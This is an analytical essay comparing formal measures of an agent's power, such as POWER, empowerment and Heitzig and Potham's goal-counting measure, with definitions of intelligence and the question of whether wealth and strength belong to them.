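Whoever measures power this way has to choose a probability distribution over goals for the average. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

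In the simplest case, the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent in a dead end stays there whatever its goal, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and remain in the one it prefers, its POWER is 2/3, the average value of the higher of the two rewards. A state adds less to POWER if the agent can visit it but not stay. If the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but must return immediately after each visit, its POWER is between 7/12 and 2/3, and closer to 7/12 the more patient it is.

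The calculation extends to k states if the agent can reach each of them in one step and remain there. The probability that k random numbers all fall below x is x^k, and from this it follows that the highest of them averages

k/(k + 1).

The second state adds 1/6 to the agent's POWER, the third adds 1/12, and the tenth adds only 1/110. If the k states are all the states there are, the agent has the most POWER possible, which is close to what Tarsney calls absolute power.

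These figures depend on the distribution of goals. Suppose a traveller has to choose between a monastery that nobody ever leaves and a town where she can practise either of two trades for life. If the three lives have independent values between 0 and 1, as above, the monastery gives her a POWER of 1/2 and the town 2/3. But suppose she comes from a devout country, where people value monastic life between 0.6 and 1 and each trade between 0 and 1. The monastery's figure then rises to 0.8 while the town's stays at 2/3, which reverses the ranking.

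Turner and colleagues respond by swapping the values among the states. If people gave the high values to one of the trades instead of the monastery, the town would give a POWER of about 0.83 and the monastery 0.5. The same is true of the other trade, so the town gives more POWER in two of the three versions. They prove that if one state offers a relabelled copy of everything worth having in another, it gives more POWER in at least as many versions as the other does, whatever the original distribution. But this counts every relabelling equally, and they acknowledge that some may be likelier than others. For a traveller who actually comes from the devout country, the monastery gives more POWER.

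An option with a higher average isn't necessarily the one most agents would choose. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of goals.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for a single quantity that would be useful to any organism. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach new places, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They also mention the board game Othello, where players improved their strategy once they discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

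Counting an agent's possible actions would not be enough, because several actions may have the same effect. Klyubin and colleagues instead measure how much information the actions carry about what the agent perceives afterwards. Let A be a sequence of n actions and S what the agent's sensors register at the end of it. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that S reveals about A on average, and

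empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S),

taken over all the ways in which the agent could pick its actions at random. If every action has a certain effect, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Two results give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. An agent in a dead end has 0 bits, and so does one whose buttons all set off the same coin toss.

Only results that the agent can perceive count toward its empowerment. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the effect, even indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it. An agent that can make a flash of light and see it has more empowerment than one that can't, whether or not the flash is useful.

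For an agent with a free choice of k lasting states, empowerment and POWER both increase with k, so they rank such agents in the same order. They can disagree when choices come in sequence. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues compare two small environments in which an agent passes through one of several intermediate states on its way to a final one. A two-day trip works the same way. On the first route, the traveller can spend the night at a northern or a southern inn, but the northern inn leads only to the northern city and the southern inn only to the southern one. On the second route, either inn leads to either city. On both routes, she could end up in either of two places over any length of time we choose, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

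The second route gives her more control, since she can have both the inn and the city she prefers. POWER reflects this. With independent rewards from 0 to 1 and γ at 1/2, it is about 0.62 on the first route and 0.67 on the second. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and give an example in which the answer depends on whether that number is odd or even.

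They concede that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by counting whole sequences of states. On the trip, this would give 1 bit for the first route, which has two possible itineraries, and 2 bits for the second, which has four. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for a version based on the sequence of what the agent perceives. The trip is therefore a fairly easy objection to meet, and it applies to the usual definition of empowerment. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, saying that POWER seems the better measure.

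Empowerment also ignores the person's goals, which is harder to fix. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot that controls which of two interfaces works. The first interface is a board of seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. At each step the person can flip a switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second interface lets the person attain any one of the goals with certainty. It allows only 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits, because the person can go for one of four goals at one of three steps, or never. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave every goal out of reach.

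This is a good objection to using empowerment as a measure of power, but POWER avoids it only with a suitable distribution of goals. If we gave every arrangement of the switches its own random reward, as in the simplest case above, the board would increase the person's POWER too. To prevent this, we have to choose a distribution that reflects the fact that nobody cares about the switches, which empowerment gives us no way to do.

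### Counting the goals a person can attain

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want to design AI systems that increase people's power without having to learn what any particular person wants. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they propose a measure that roughly counts the goals a person can attain. They describe this power as "informationally and cognitively constrained" because it depends on what the person knows and how well they choose. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), they derive a revised version of the measure from axioms.

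A goal in this work is a set of states in which the person has what they want, so it is either attained or not. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain g if they were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. To estimate C(g), one needs a model of how the person would actually behave with that goal, including their mistakes and their beliefs about other people. The person's power in bits is then

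log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of C(g)^ζ,

where the exponent ζ must be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham set it at 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment.

Seven axioms lead to this formula:

- It doesn't matter which goal has which probability, only how many goals have each.
- Raising any of the probabilities raises power, with no sudden jumps.
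- In comparing two situations, we can ignore a goal that is equally attainable in both.
- Adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- Moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Multiplying every probability by the same discount leaves the order of situations unchanged.
- If a person is in two situations that don't affect each other, and their goals combine one from each, the amounts of power add up.

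The first four imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal. The fifth makes each term grow faster than the probability, and the sixth then makes each term a power of the probability with an exponent above 1. The seventh produces the logarithm. For instance, someone who can choose any of four meals and any of eight films can bring about 32 combinations. That gives log₂ 32 = 5 bits, which is 2 bits for the meals plus 3 for the films.

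The first axiom gives the power to move currents of air as much weight as a judge's power to pass a death sentence, if each is one goal on the list. This is hard to accept for anyone persuaded by Lukes's argument that some outcomes matter far more than others. The result also depends on how the list divides up goals, because some goals come in many more variations than others, as Heitzig and Potham warn. Someone who could have any of forty kinds of tea, and nothing else, would have 5.3 bits of power if the list named each kind separately and none if it included only "tea". Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal instead, which avoids the need to draw up a list but also makes every arrangement of a board of useless switches a goal.

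The fifth axiom reverses a principle of welfare economics that favours transfers from rich to poor. Heitzig and Potham defend it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes give 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, each with probability 1/2 if its toss is chosen, and give 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits.

A higher exponent gives more weight to reliability. Setting discounting aside, suppose one person could attain any of eight goals half the time, while another could attain two of them for certain and the other six never. With an exponent of 2, the first person's sum is 8 × 0.5² = 2, so both people have 1 bit. With an exponent just above 1, the first person would have nearly 2 bits and the second would still have 1. With an exponent of 3, the first person would have 0 bits.

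Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 mainly for symmetry. If a person can decide for certain which of k outcomes occurs, their power is log₂ k. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever they do, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham regard the second case as one in which nature has all the power, and think it should be as far below zero as the first is above it, which requires ζ = 2. This isn't a strong reason, because it is unclear why a powerless person should have negative power rather than none, and the 2026 version otherwise rules out negative power by requiring that some goal already holds in every state.

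Treating eight goals that can each be achieved with probability 1/2 as equivalent to two certain ones also conflicts with averaging over goals. If a person is equally likely to have any of the eight goals, they will succeed half the time in the first case and a quarter of the time in the second, so by that standard they have twice as much power in the first case. One could defend preferring reliability by pointing out that many plans have several steps. A plan that needs two independent successes always works if each is certain, but works only a quarter of the time if each has a probability of 1/2.

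Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how closely empowerment and the new measure agree in environments not designed to make them disagree. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which the person chooses one of eight actions and every possible outcome is a goal. They assumed perfect choices and used an exponent of 1. Even though these conditions favour agreement, the two measures' rankings of states had an average correlation of only 0.58 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement), which means they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order.

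### A safe with 10,000 combinations

Suppose a thief finds a safe that opens with one of 10,000 possible combinations, and she has no idea which. She can leave it shut or try one combination, but if she gets it wrong, the safe locks for good.

POWER uses the best policy for each goal. For someone who wants the contents, that policy is to enter the right combination, whether or not the agent knows it. The thief therefore counts as able to choose between an open safe and a shut one, and her POWER is 2/3, the same as the owner's. Empowerment gives a similar answer if we calculate it for the safe as it is. Her actions can produce two different results, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

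Heitzig and Potham's measure uses a model of what the thief would do to pursue each goal. If she wanted the contents, she would guess the combination and succeed one time in 10,000, but she could be sure of keeping the safe shut. Her power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities, 1² + (1/10,000)², which is almost exactly 0 bits. If someone tells her the combination, she can be sure of achieving either goal, so she has 1 bit.

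Turner and colleagues recognise the problem in another appendix. There is a policy under which any reader of their paper would buy a winning lottery ticket, but they think it would be a mistake to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually use, informally the best one it knows about. They illustrate it with an agent that can go left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number.

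With rewards from 0 to 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random averages 1/2. Once it has found everything except the two rare actions, it can choose among three final states and averages 3/4. If it knows everything, it can choose among five and averages 5/6. Its knowledge also affects which way it should go to gain power. The original measure rates the right side higher, at 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that hasn't found the rare actions averages 2/3 on the left side and only 1/2 on the right.

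The table applies these measures, without discounting, to the thief and to another thief who has time for 5,000 different guesses and so opens the safe half the time.

| | POWER, best policy | POWER, policy she knows | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|
| No combination, one try | 0.667 | 0.50002 | about 0 bits |
| No combination, 5,000 tries | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.32 bits |
| Knows the combination | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 bit |

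Neither learning the combination nor having more time changes POWER in the first column, but both change the values in the other columns.

One could make POWER reflect the thief's ignorance, without changing its definition, by treating the combination as random. Every guess would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so the best policy would do no better than hers. Empowerment changes in the same way, and Klyubin and colleagues observe that an agent may gain empowerment by learning about the state of its surroundings. But the model would then describe the thief's beliefs about the safe, and her knowledge would be part of her environment.

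People can also know their options and still choose badly. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who chooses among buttons that each lead to a different outcome, and who sometimes presses the wrong one. Suppose the person is eleven times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one.

| Buttons | POWER | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit | 0.75 bits |
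| 10 | 0.91 | 3.3 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.6 bits | 0 bits |

With a hundred buttons, the person presses the right one only a tenth of the time, and 100 × 0.1² = 1, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure is highest at ten buttons, whereas POWER and empowerment are always higher when there are more options. An AI system that used Heitzig and Potham's measure would therefore not overwhelm people with choices.

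### Having a winning strategy and knowing it

Logicians have a more precise account of what the thief lacks. They use logics of strategic ability, which are formal languages for stating what an agent or a group can bring about. The best known, alternating-time temporal logic, can express that a group has a strategy that guarantees an outcome whatever everyone else does. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge* (2007), explain its limits with a banker who sets the code of a safe and a robber who will be locked in the vault if he types the wrong one.

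In the original logic, everyone knows the state of the world, so the robber can open the safe by typing 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if it is 1. Other logicians added a way to express what agents know, but the extended logic still allowed this strategy, even though a robber who doesn't know the code can't follow it. An obvious fix is to allow only strategies in which the agent takes the same action in situations it can't tell apart.

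Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. The strategy "type 23087 whatever happens" prescribes the same action everywhere and would work, but the existence of such a strategy still isn't enough to make the robber able to open the safe. He knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but not which one. To be able to open the safe, he needs a single strategy that succeeds in every situation he might be in, as far as he can tell. Philosophers would say that he knows *de dicto* that there is a winning strategy, but doesn't know *de re*, of any particular strategy, that it wins. Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek built this distinction into a logic in 2004.

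Goranko (2024), in lecture notes on these logics, distinguishes between an agent having a strategy for reaching a goal, knowing that she has one, and knowing what it is. For example, a tenant who has lost her front door key may be carrying a neighbour's key that happens to open the same door. She has a way in, but she may not know it. Even if she learns that something she has with her will open the door, she may not realise that it is the neighbour's key.

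POWER requires only that a winning strategy exists. Heitzig and Potham's measure is closer to requiring that the person knows one, but it allows for degrees. A robber who has narrowed the code down to two possibilities and one who has no idea both fail the logical test of knowing a winning strategy, since neither can guarantee success. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the first robber 0.32 bits and the second almost none. A measure with degrees seems more useful for comparing actors' power, because few people can guarantee anything important.

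The agent who knows the strategy doesn't have to be the one who carries it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to work out how to start production. The plan is feasible if the consultants can find it and the company's managers and employees can execute it. This suggests that power can be thought of separately from intelligence, as what an actor could do if somebody gave it the right plan.

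### Which measure separates power from intelligence

That is roughly what POWER measures, so it separates power from intelligence better than the others. Because it assumes the best policy for every goal, a difference in POWER between two states can only come from what the states make possible. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for intelligence instead holds one agent's policy fixed and scores it across many environments. Aird and Shovelain count factual beliefs as intelligence, so in their terms the thief who learns the safe's combination gains intelligence but no power. Learning the combination doesn't increase the thief's POWER either. Heitzig and Potham's measure, like Hobbes's definition, does count knowledge as a source of power.

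However, POWER achieves the separation by treating everyone as if they knew everything relevant to their goals. If some sequence of words would persuade a guard to open the gate, the rich prisoner has a policy of saying it, so POWER counts her as free to leave. Likewise, anyone with a telephone might count as able to gain high office by saying the right things in a few calls. Differences in wealth and position would then matter much less than they do in real life, where nobody knows which words would work.

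The table of thieves shows another drawback of POWER. Most people would call time for 5,000 guesses a source of power, and it doesn't depend on how clever the thief is. But it adds nothing to her POWER, because someone who knows the combination needs only one try. POWER therefore leaves out the value of anything that helps mainly by making up for ignorance, such as spare time, savings to cover mistakes, or a second chance.

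Heitzig and Potham's measure does better on both points and is more useful for predicting what people will achieve or deciding how to help them. But it can't show whether someone has little power because they lack means or because they don't know how to use them. A thief who knows the combination and a thief with a drill that opens the safe every time each have 1 bit of power by this measure. Empowerment can be calculated with or without taking the agent's ignorance into account, as with the safe, but it also counts influence that nobody wants.

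A compromise is to hold knowledge constant. The second version of POWER works with any rule for choosing policies, so we could apply the same rule to every actor, such as what a reasonably well-informed adult would do with that actor's position, money and allies. Differences between actors would then reflect their means, and nobody would get credit for a lucky guess at a combination. We could also hold the means constant and vary the rule to see how much an actor loses through ignorance. For the thief with one try, this loss is about 0.17 (0.667 minus 0.50002).

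Even after we have agreed on the goals, there is no single correct figure for how much power the extra time provides, because the figure depends on how much we assume the thieves know. The 4,999 extra guesses are worth 0.083 to thieves who don't know the combination and nothing to thieves who do.

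## Definitions of intelligence that also count wealth and strength

POWER is calculated as if every actor followed the best possible policy, so it varies only with the actors' circumstances. Several well-known definitions of intelligence, at least as worded, also include circumstances, though one would expect them to leave these out. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter's own definition, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", would serve equally well as a definition of flexible power.

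Other definitions in the collection are just as broad. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and Marvin Minsky defines it as "the ability to solve hard problems". The psychologist Robert Sternberg describes it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your society and culture. The Encyclopaedia Britannica's entry mentions adapting to an environment by changing it or finding a new one, and having money makes it easier to move.

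A few definitions are narrower. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", where "computational" excludes wealth and strength. The psychologist Cyril Burt wanted to measure an intellectual quality and rule out the effects of a child's zeal and industry. That would exclude willpower, which Aird also preferred to count as power.

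Legg and Hutter could have added a word like "mental" to their definition, but *Universal Intelligence* (2007) explains why they name no particular abilities. They regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, and a machine might get the same effect from abilities that humans lack. They also complain that if intelligence is defined as abstract thinking, as the psychologist Lewis Terman defined it, abstract thinking must then be defined.

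### The billion-dollar objection

Aird objected to the broad definitions in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, a post he wrote shortly before the essay with Shovelain. His argument has four steps:

1. By Legg and Hutter's definition, anything that improves an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments adds to its intelligence.
2. A billion dollars would greatly improve Aird's ability to do this.
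3. The money need not change anything that people normally call intelligence. He could spend it on courses, or retire and study all day, but he could also use it to get what he wants without learning anything.
4. So the definition, read literally, covers more than intelligence.

The same argument applies to physical strength, good looks, charisma and influential friends. If intelligence is defined this way, equating it with power would not be a mistake, contrary to Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026).

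Money arguably helps in enough environments to count as intelligence under these definitions. A billion US dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job and any country, between 1900 and 2020, which is a wide range by ordinary standards. Aird acknowledges that intelligence probably helps in more environments, since the money would have been useless before about 1700 and may be useless again by the year 3000. But some of what people count as intelligence is much narrower. Knowing when each American president was born and died, for example, helps with fewer goals than a fortune does.

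Aird doesn't think the problem is serious in practice, because readers already know roughly what "intelligence" means and probably won't notice that the definition covers wealth. To exclude wealth, he considers adding "mental" or "intellectual", though either word would then need defining, or listing examples such as learning and remembering. He prefers to test whether an ability helps an actor choose plans as well as carry them out, as he later did with Shovelain.

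### Why a bank balance drops out of the formula

Legg and Hutter also express their definition as a formula, and the objection doesn't apply to it. They describe every situation as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and then the cycle repeats. The agent is just a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment is a rule for what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives. The formula has no separate term for goals because the rewards determine what counts as success.

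In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which wins half the time. Guessing either zero or two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The intelligence of an agent π is then

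Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts twice as much as one that takes 11. The sum includes every environment whose total reward is bounded and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test.

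An agent needs to do well in many environments to get a high score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that remembers which actions have paid off and usually repeats them. Adding up scores from many environments also reduces the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a player gets ten dollars for saying "yes" in any round except the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots a player who says it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive, but would do worse in most other games.

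Suppose a world has two equally complex versions, one in which the agent starts out poor and one in which it starts out rich. The table gives invented rewards for the schoolteacher and for an accountant who is better at managing money.

| | Starts poor | Starts rich | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Accountant | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The billion dollars moves the teacher from the first column to the second. The teacher's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.7, while an accountant who is still poor gets 0.3. But the formula averages both columns for each person, so the gift changes neither average and the accountant still has the higher score. A person's bank balance is part of the environment, and the formula already covers environments with every possible bank balance.

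Strength is excluded for the same reason. The agent can send the signal "lift", but the environment determines whether the crate leaves the ground. Charisma is only partly excluded. A rule can specify what to say to a nervous stranger, but a pleasant voice and a trustworthy face belong to the environment. The plan-choice test divided persuasiveness in much the same way.

Knowledge is harder to classify. The formula scores an agent from its first exchange with the environment, so anything the agent learns after that is part of its history, not its rule. If we start the clock at a thief's birth, learning the combination of a safe adds nothing to her intelligence, just as finding a wallet would add nothing. If we start it on the evening of the burglary, her rule already includes the combination, and she scores slightly higher than an otherwise identical thief who doesn't know it. Aird and Shovelain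 count factual beliefs as intelligence in either case. Legg and Hutter lean the other way. They say that being able to solve a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence has more to do with how fast one learns.

### Where the agent ends

A commenter under Aird's post defended the formula, arguing that having a billion dollars depends on the state of the world, and that the only thing an agent brings to every environment is its ability to reason. The commenter thought Aird had confused the ability to achieve goals in one fixed environment, which depends on power and resources, with the ability to get high rewards across many environments. In the table above, the columns differ in power and the rows differ in intelligence.

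Aird answered that this works for money but not so clearly for strength or charisma, which we regard as properties of a person. Unless the mind is separate from the body, a person's intelligence is as much a physical fact as the size of their biceps. It seems arbitrary to assign the brain to the agent and the arms to the environment. The commenter replied that the formula evaluates learning algorithms, and that it makes no sense to call one algorithm physically stronger than another, but conceded that the boundary between agent and environment is fuzzier for an agent that is part of the physical world.

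Aird then accepted that the formula works, given this division. He still objected that the collection of definitions gives the informal wording without mentioning the division, and this objection is mostly fair. The collection describes intelligence as a property of an individual agent, which arguably excludes a bank account, but it gives readers no reason to think that muscles are excluded. Minsky's and Goertzel's definitions, at least as quoted there, have the same gap.

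Legg and Hutter also put reward in the environment, although they point out that the pain of touching something hot arises inside a person. They do this because an agent that controlled its own reward could simply give itself the maximum, like someone taking drugs, and the measure would become meaningless. They admit that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system. If a person's own pain can count as part of the environment, it isn't especially odd to treat a person's arms the same way. But this also means that the formula excludes strength because of a modelling choice that we couldn't have discovered by examining people.

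A similar exchange took place under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, because he knows what the friend wants and trusts the friend to plan a route. A reader asked whether he would distinguish this kind of intelligence from wealth and power, which also help an agent achieve its goals. Another reader answered that wealth and intelligence are "both kinds of power", and that the main difference is that wealth is outside the agent, so when only the agent's surroundings change, its wealth will fluctuate but its intelligence will stay the same.

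This suggests testing what still works when the person moves somewhere else. The test gives the same result as the formula for money but not for strength.

| | Still works after a move? | Part of the agent in the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Money in a local bank | Often not | No |
| Strong arms | Yes | No |
| Skill with strangers | Mostly | Yes |
| Knowing one city's streets | Only in that city | Only if present from the start |

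Yudkowsky says a friend's knowledge of a city can be seen as a relation between the friend and the city, and so as a property of both. A reader who called intelligence a kind of power admitted that the boundary between intelligence and surroundings may be a matter of convention. If someone thinks clearly only while taking a certain drug, we could call the drug part of their intelligence or part of their surroundings. Either way, moving them to a country without the drug would lower their performance.

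### Dividing by resources

One can measure an agent's resources and correct for them instead of deciding which side of the boundary each resource falls on. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed treating intelligence as what an agent achieves divided by the resources it uses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition, which Legg and Hutter also list, has a similar aim, since it refers to making the best use of limited resources, including time.

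Dividing results by resources can misjudge ability, because results seldom grow in proportion to resources. Suppose a candidate with $1,000,000 wins 50,000 votes, while a rival with $100,000 wins 20,000. The rival gets 0.2 votes per dollar and the candidate only 0.05, so the rival appears to be four times as good a campaigner. But the first $100,000 probably buys the easiest votes. If the candidate would have won 25,000 votes on the rival's budget, she is the better campaigner. In that case, dividing by resources overcorrects for her wealth, so the score still depends on how much money she has.

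It also requires a common unit for resources. A prisoner with a telephone and a general with a tank division have such different means that we can't say who has more without asking what each could do with them. The answer depends partly on how clever they are, which is what we were trying to measure. One way to avoid both problems, raised in discussions of Yudkowsky's proposal, is to give two programs the same computers and robots and see which gets more done. The one that does is more intelligent, and either program is more powerful with more equipment. This removes wealth from the comparison without requiring a common unit, though it is easier to arrange with programs than with people.

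Legg and Hutter reject building resource limits into the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They also accept that a machine could score highly by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table, an example from the philosopher Ned Block, if it did well enough across environments. They would measure efficiency separately, as intelligence per unit of computation.

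If we divide by resources and count brain tissue as one of them, we have to rank the rat far above us. The formula makes no deduction for brain tissue and leaves muscles and money out altogether. The ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is closer to the formula here, since we call people clever without asking how much energy their brains consume. But an engineer deciding which of two programs to run would also want to know how efficient they are.

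François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it has had. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand games with a paid coach, the first has shown more intelligence by this measure. Money can buy coaching and practice, so accounting for experience removes much of the advantage wealth gives a learner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that Chollet sees AI researchers as wavering between defining intelligence as success at particular tasks and defining it as the ability to adapt. His definition favours the second. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives fast learners higher scores, because slow learners miss out on rewards, but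 it gives no credit for starting with less knowledge.

In Chollet's original ARC test, the solver uses a few examples to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. The test is designed so that strength and charisma don't help. Money can still affect the score, because an AI system can often improve its answers by using more computation, which someone has to pay for. The organisation that runs the ARC tests therefore publishes the cost per task alongside each system's score. The cost figure adds information that Chollet's definition leaves out, since that definition mainly adjusts for knowledge and practice. Publishing cost and score separately also avoids having to assume that twice the spending should bring twice the score.

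### Counting the surroundings as part of intelligence

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. It argues that an agent has this disposition only together with its context, which can include tools, other people and the layout of a city. The proposals above all assume instead that intelligence belongs to the agent and that its surroundings are a source of distortion.

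Barack and Jaegle start with a battery, a wire and a socket. Connected, the three will light any bulb screwed into the socket, but no one or two of them can do so without the rest, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole system. They then adapt an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease. Otto can find his way from his Manhattan hotel to a museum, slowly and with wrong turns, because the streets form a regular grid. With a notebook of directions, he gets there much more reliably. A man with the same condition who has lost his phone in the woods can only wander. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the notebook and the grid are parts of the system that navigates.

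One objection, which they call profound, is that the notebook may be something Otto needs and not part of what is intelligent. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks carbon dioxide is part of the plant. They answer by adding a condition that excludes whatever is present across all types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do arithmetic, so oxygen is only a background requirement. The notebook counts because it helps him with navigation in particular.

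This condition seems to exclude a fortune, which helps with nearly every kind of task and so is more like oxygen than a notebook. But it would include a map of Manhattan bought with that fortune. The condition would therefore count the least fungible resources as part of intelligence and leave out the most fungible. It would often include strength, which helps a toolmaker shape stone but doesn't help anyone solve a crossword. It would also exclude reasoning ability, which helps with almost everything, but Barack and Jaegle exempt the agent, which they say the condition takes for granted. The condition is therefore little help in deciding where the agent ends.

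Barack and Jaegle accept that a comparison of intelligence between people in different settings may have no answer. Fred, a toolmaker in the Old Stone Age, has spent years learning to make the best hand axes of his time. George lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated factory without paying much attention. George makes far better tools with far less effort, but most of us would hesitate to call him more intelligent. Raising Fred in George's world wouldn't settle the matter, because Fred succeeded partly because of traits that might not help him there, such as a willingness to submit to a harsh apprenticeship. Barack and Jaegle consider the question of which man is more intelligent badly posed unless it specifies a context and a task.

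They are right that we can't observe Fred's ability apart from every setting. But their battery example suggests a reply. A battery alone can't light a bulb, but it has, as they say, a disposition to produce current, and one battery can produce more than another. We could likewise use "intelligence" for what the agent contributes and "performance" for what the agent and its surroundings achieve together. To find out what Fred contributes, we would compare him with people who have had the same tools and training. Barack and Jaegle allow such comparisons when the context and the task are fixed, and they don't much mind if someone uses "agent" for the agent together with its context. The dispute is then partly verbal. The billion-dollar objection shows why the narrower use of "intelligence" is worth keeping, because without it we have no word for what stayed the same when the teacher became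 rich.

### A broad definition without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel stay closer to Legg and Hutter. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments "through the use of information", and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. The added phrase excludes a boulder that crushes whatever is in its way, and seems meant to exclude sheer strength. It less clearly excludes wealth, since a billionaire who buys a newspaper company also uses information about who owns it and what they would accept. To exclude wealth, we would have to count only the part of the billionaire's success that comes from using information well, which again means comparing people with equal means.

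Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with Legg and Hutter mainly over whether intelligence is a single quantity. They see no non-arbitrary way to sort the many possible goals and environments into types and decide how much each type matters. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give it a very different score. They expect AI systems to be "strange intelligences", far better than humans at some things and worse at others, sometimes within the same field. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They also would not infer broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

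They also warn against judging a system in surroundings that don't suit it. Humans would achieve very little in the deep sea or in interstellar space, but it would be unfair to call them unintelligent for that. It would be just as unfair to call a computer running a language model unintelligent because it can't work in the desert without electricity. This agrees with the formula, because the power supply is a resource like the teacher's money, and being in a bad place wouldn't lower an agent's score.

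Barack and Jaegle give a simple example of the problem of weights. Suppose agent A scores 1 on one test and 0 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights they tie. If the weights sum to 1 and the first test has weight w, A's total is w and B's is 0.5, so A ranks higher when w is above 0.5. Ranking them requires a view about which test matters more, just as ranking the veto and the boost required a view about what club members want.

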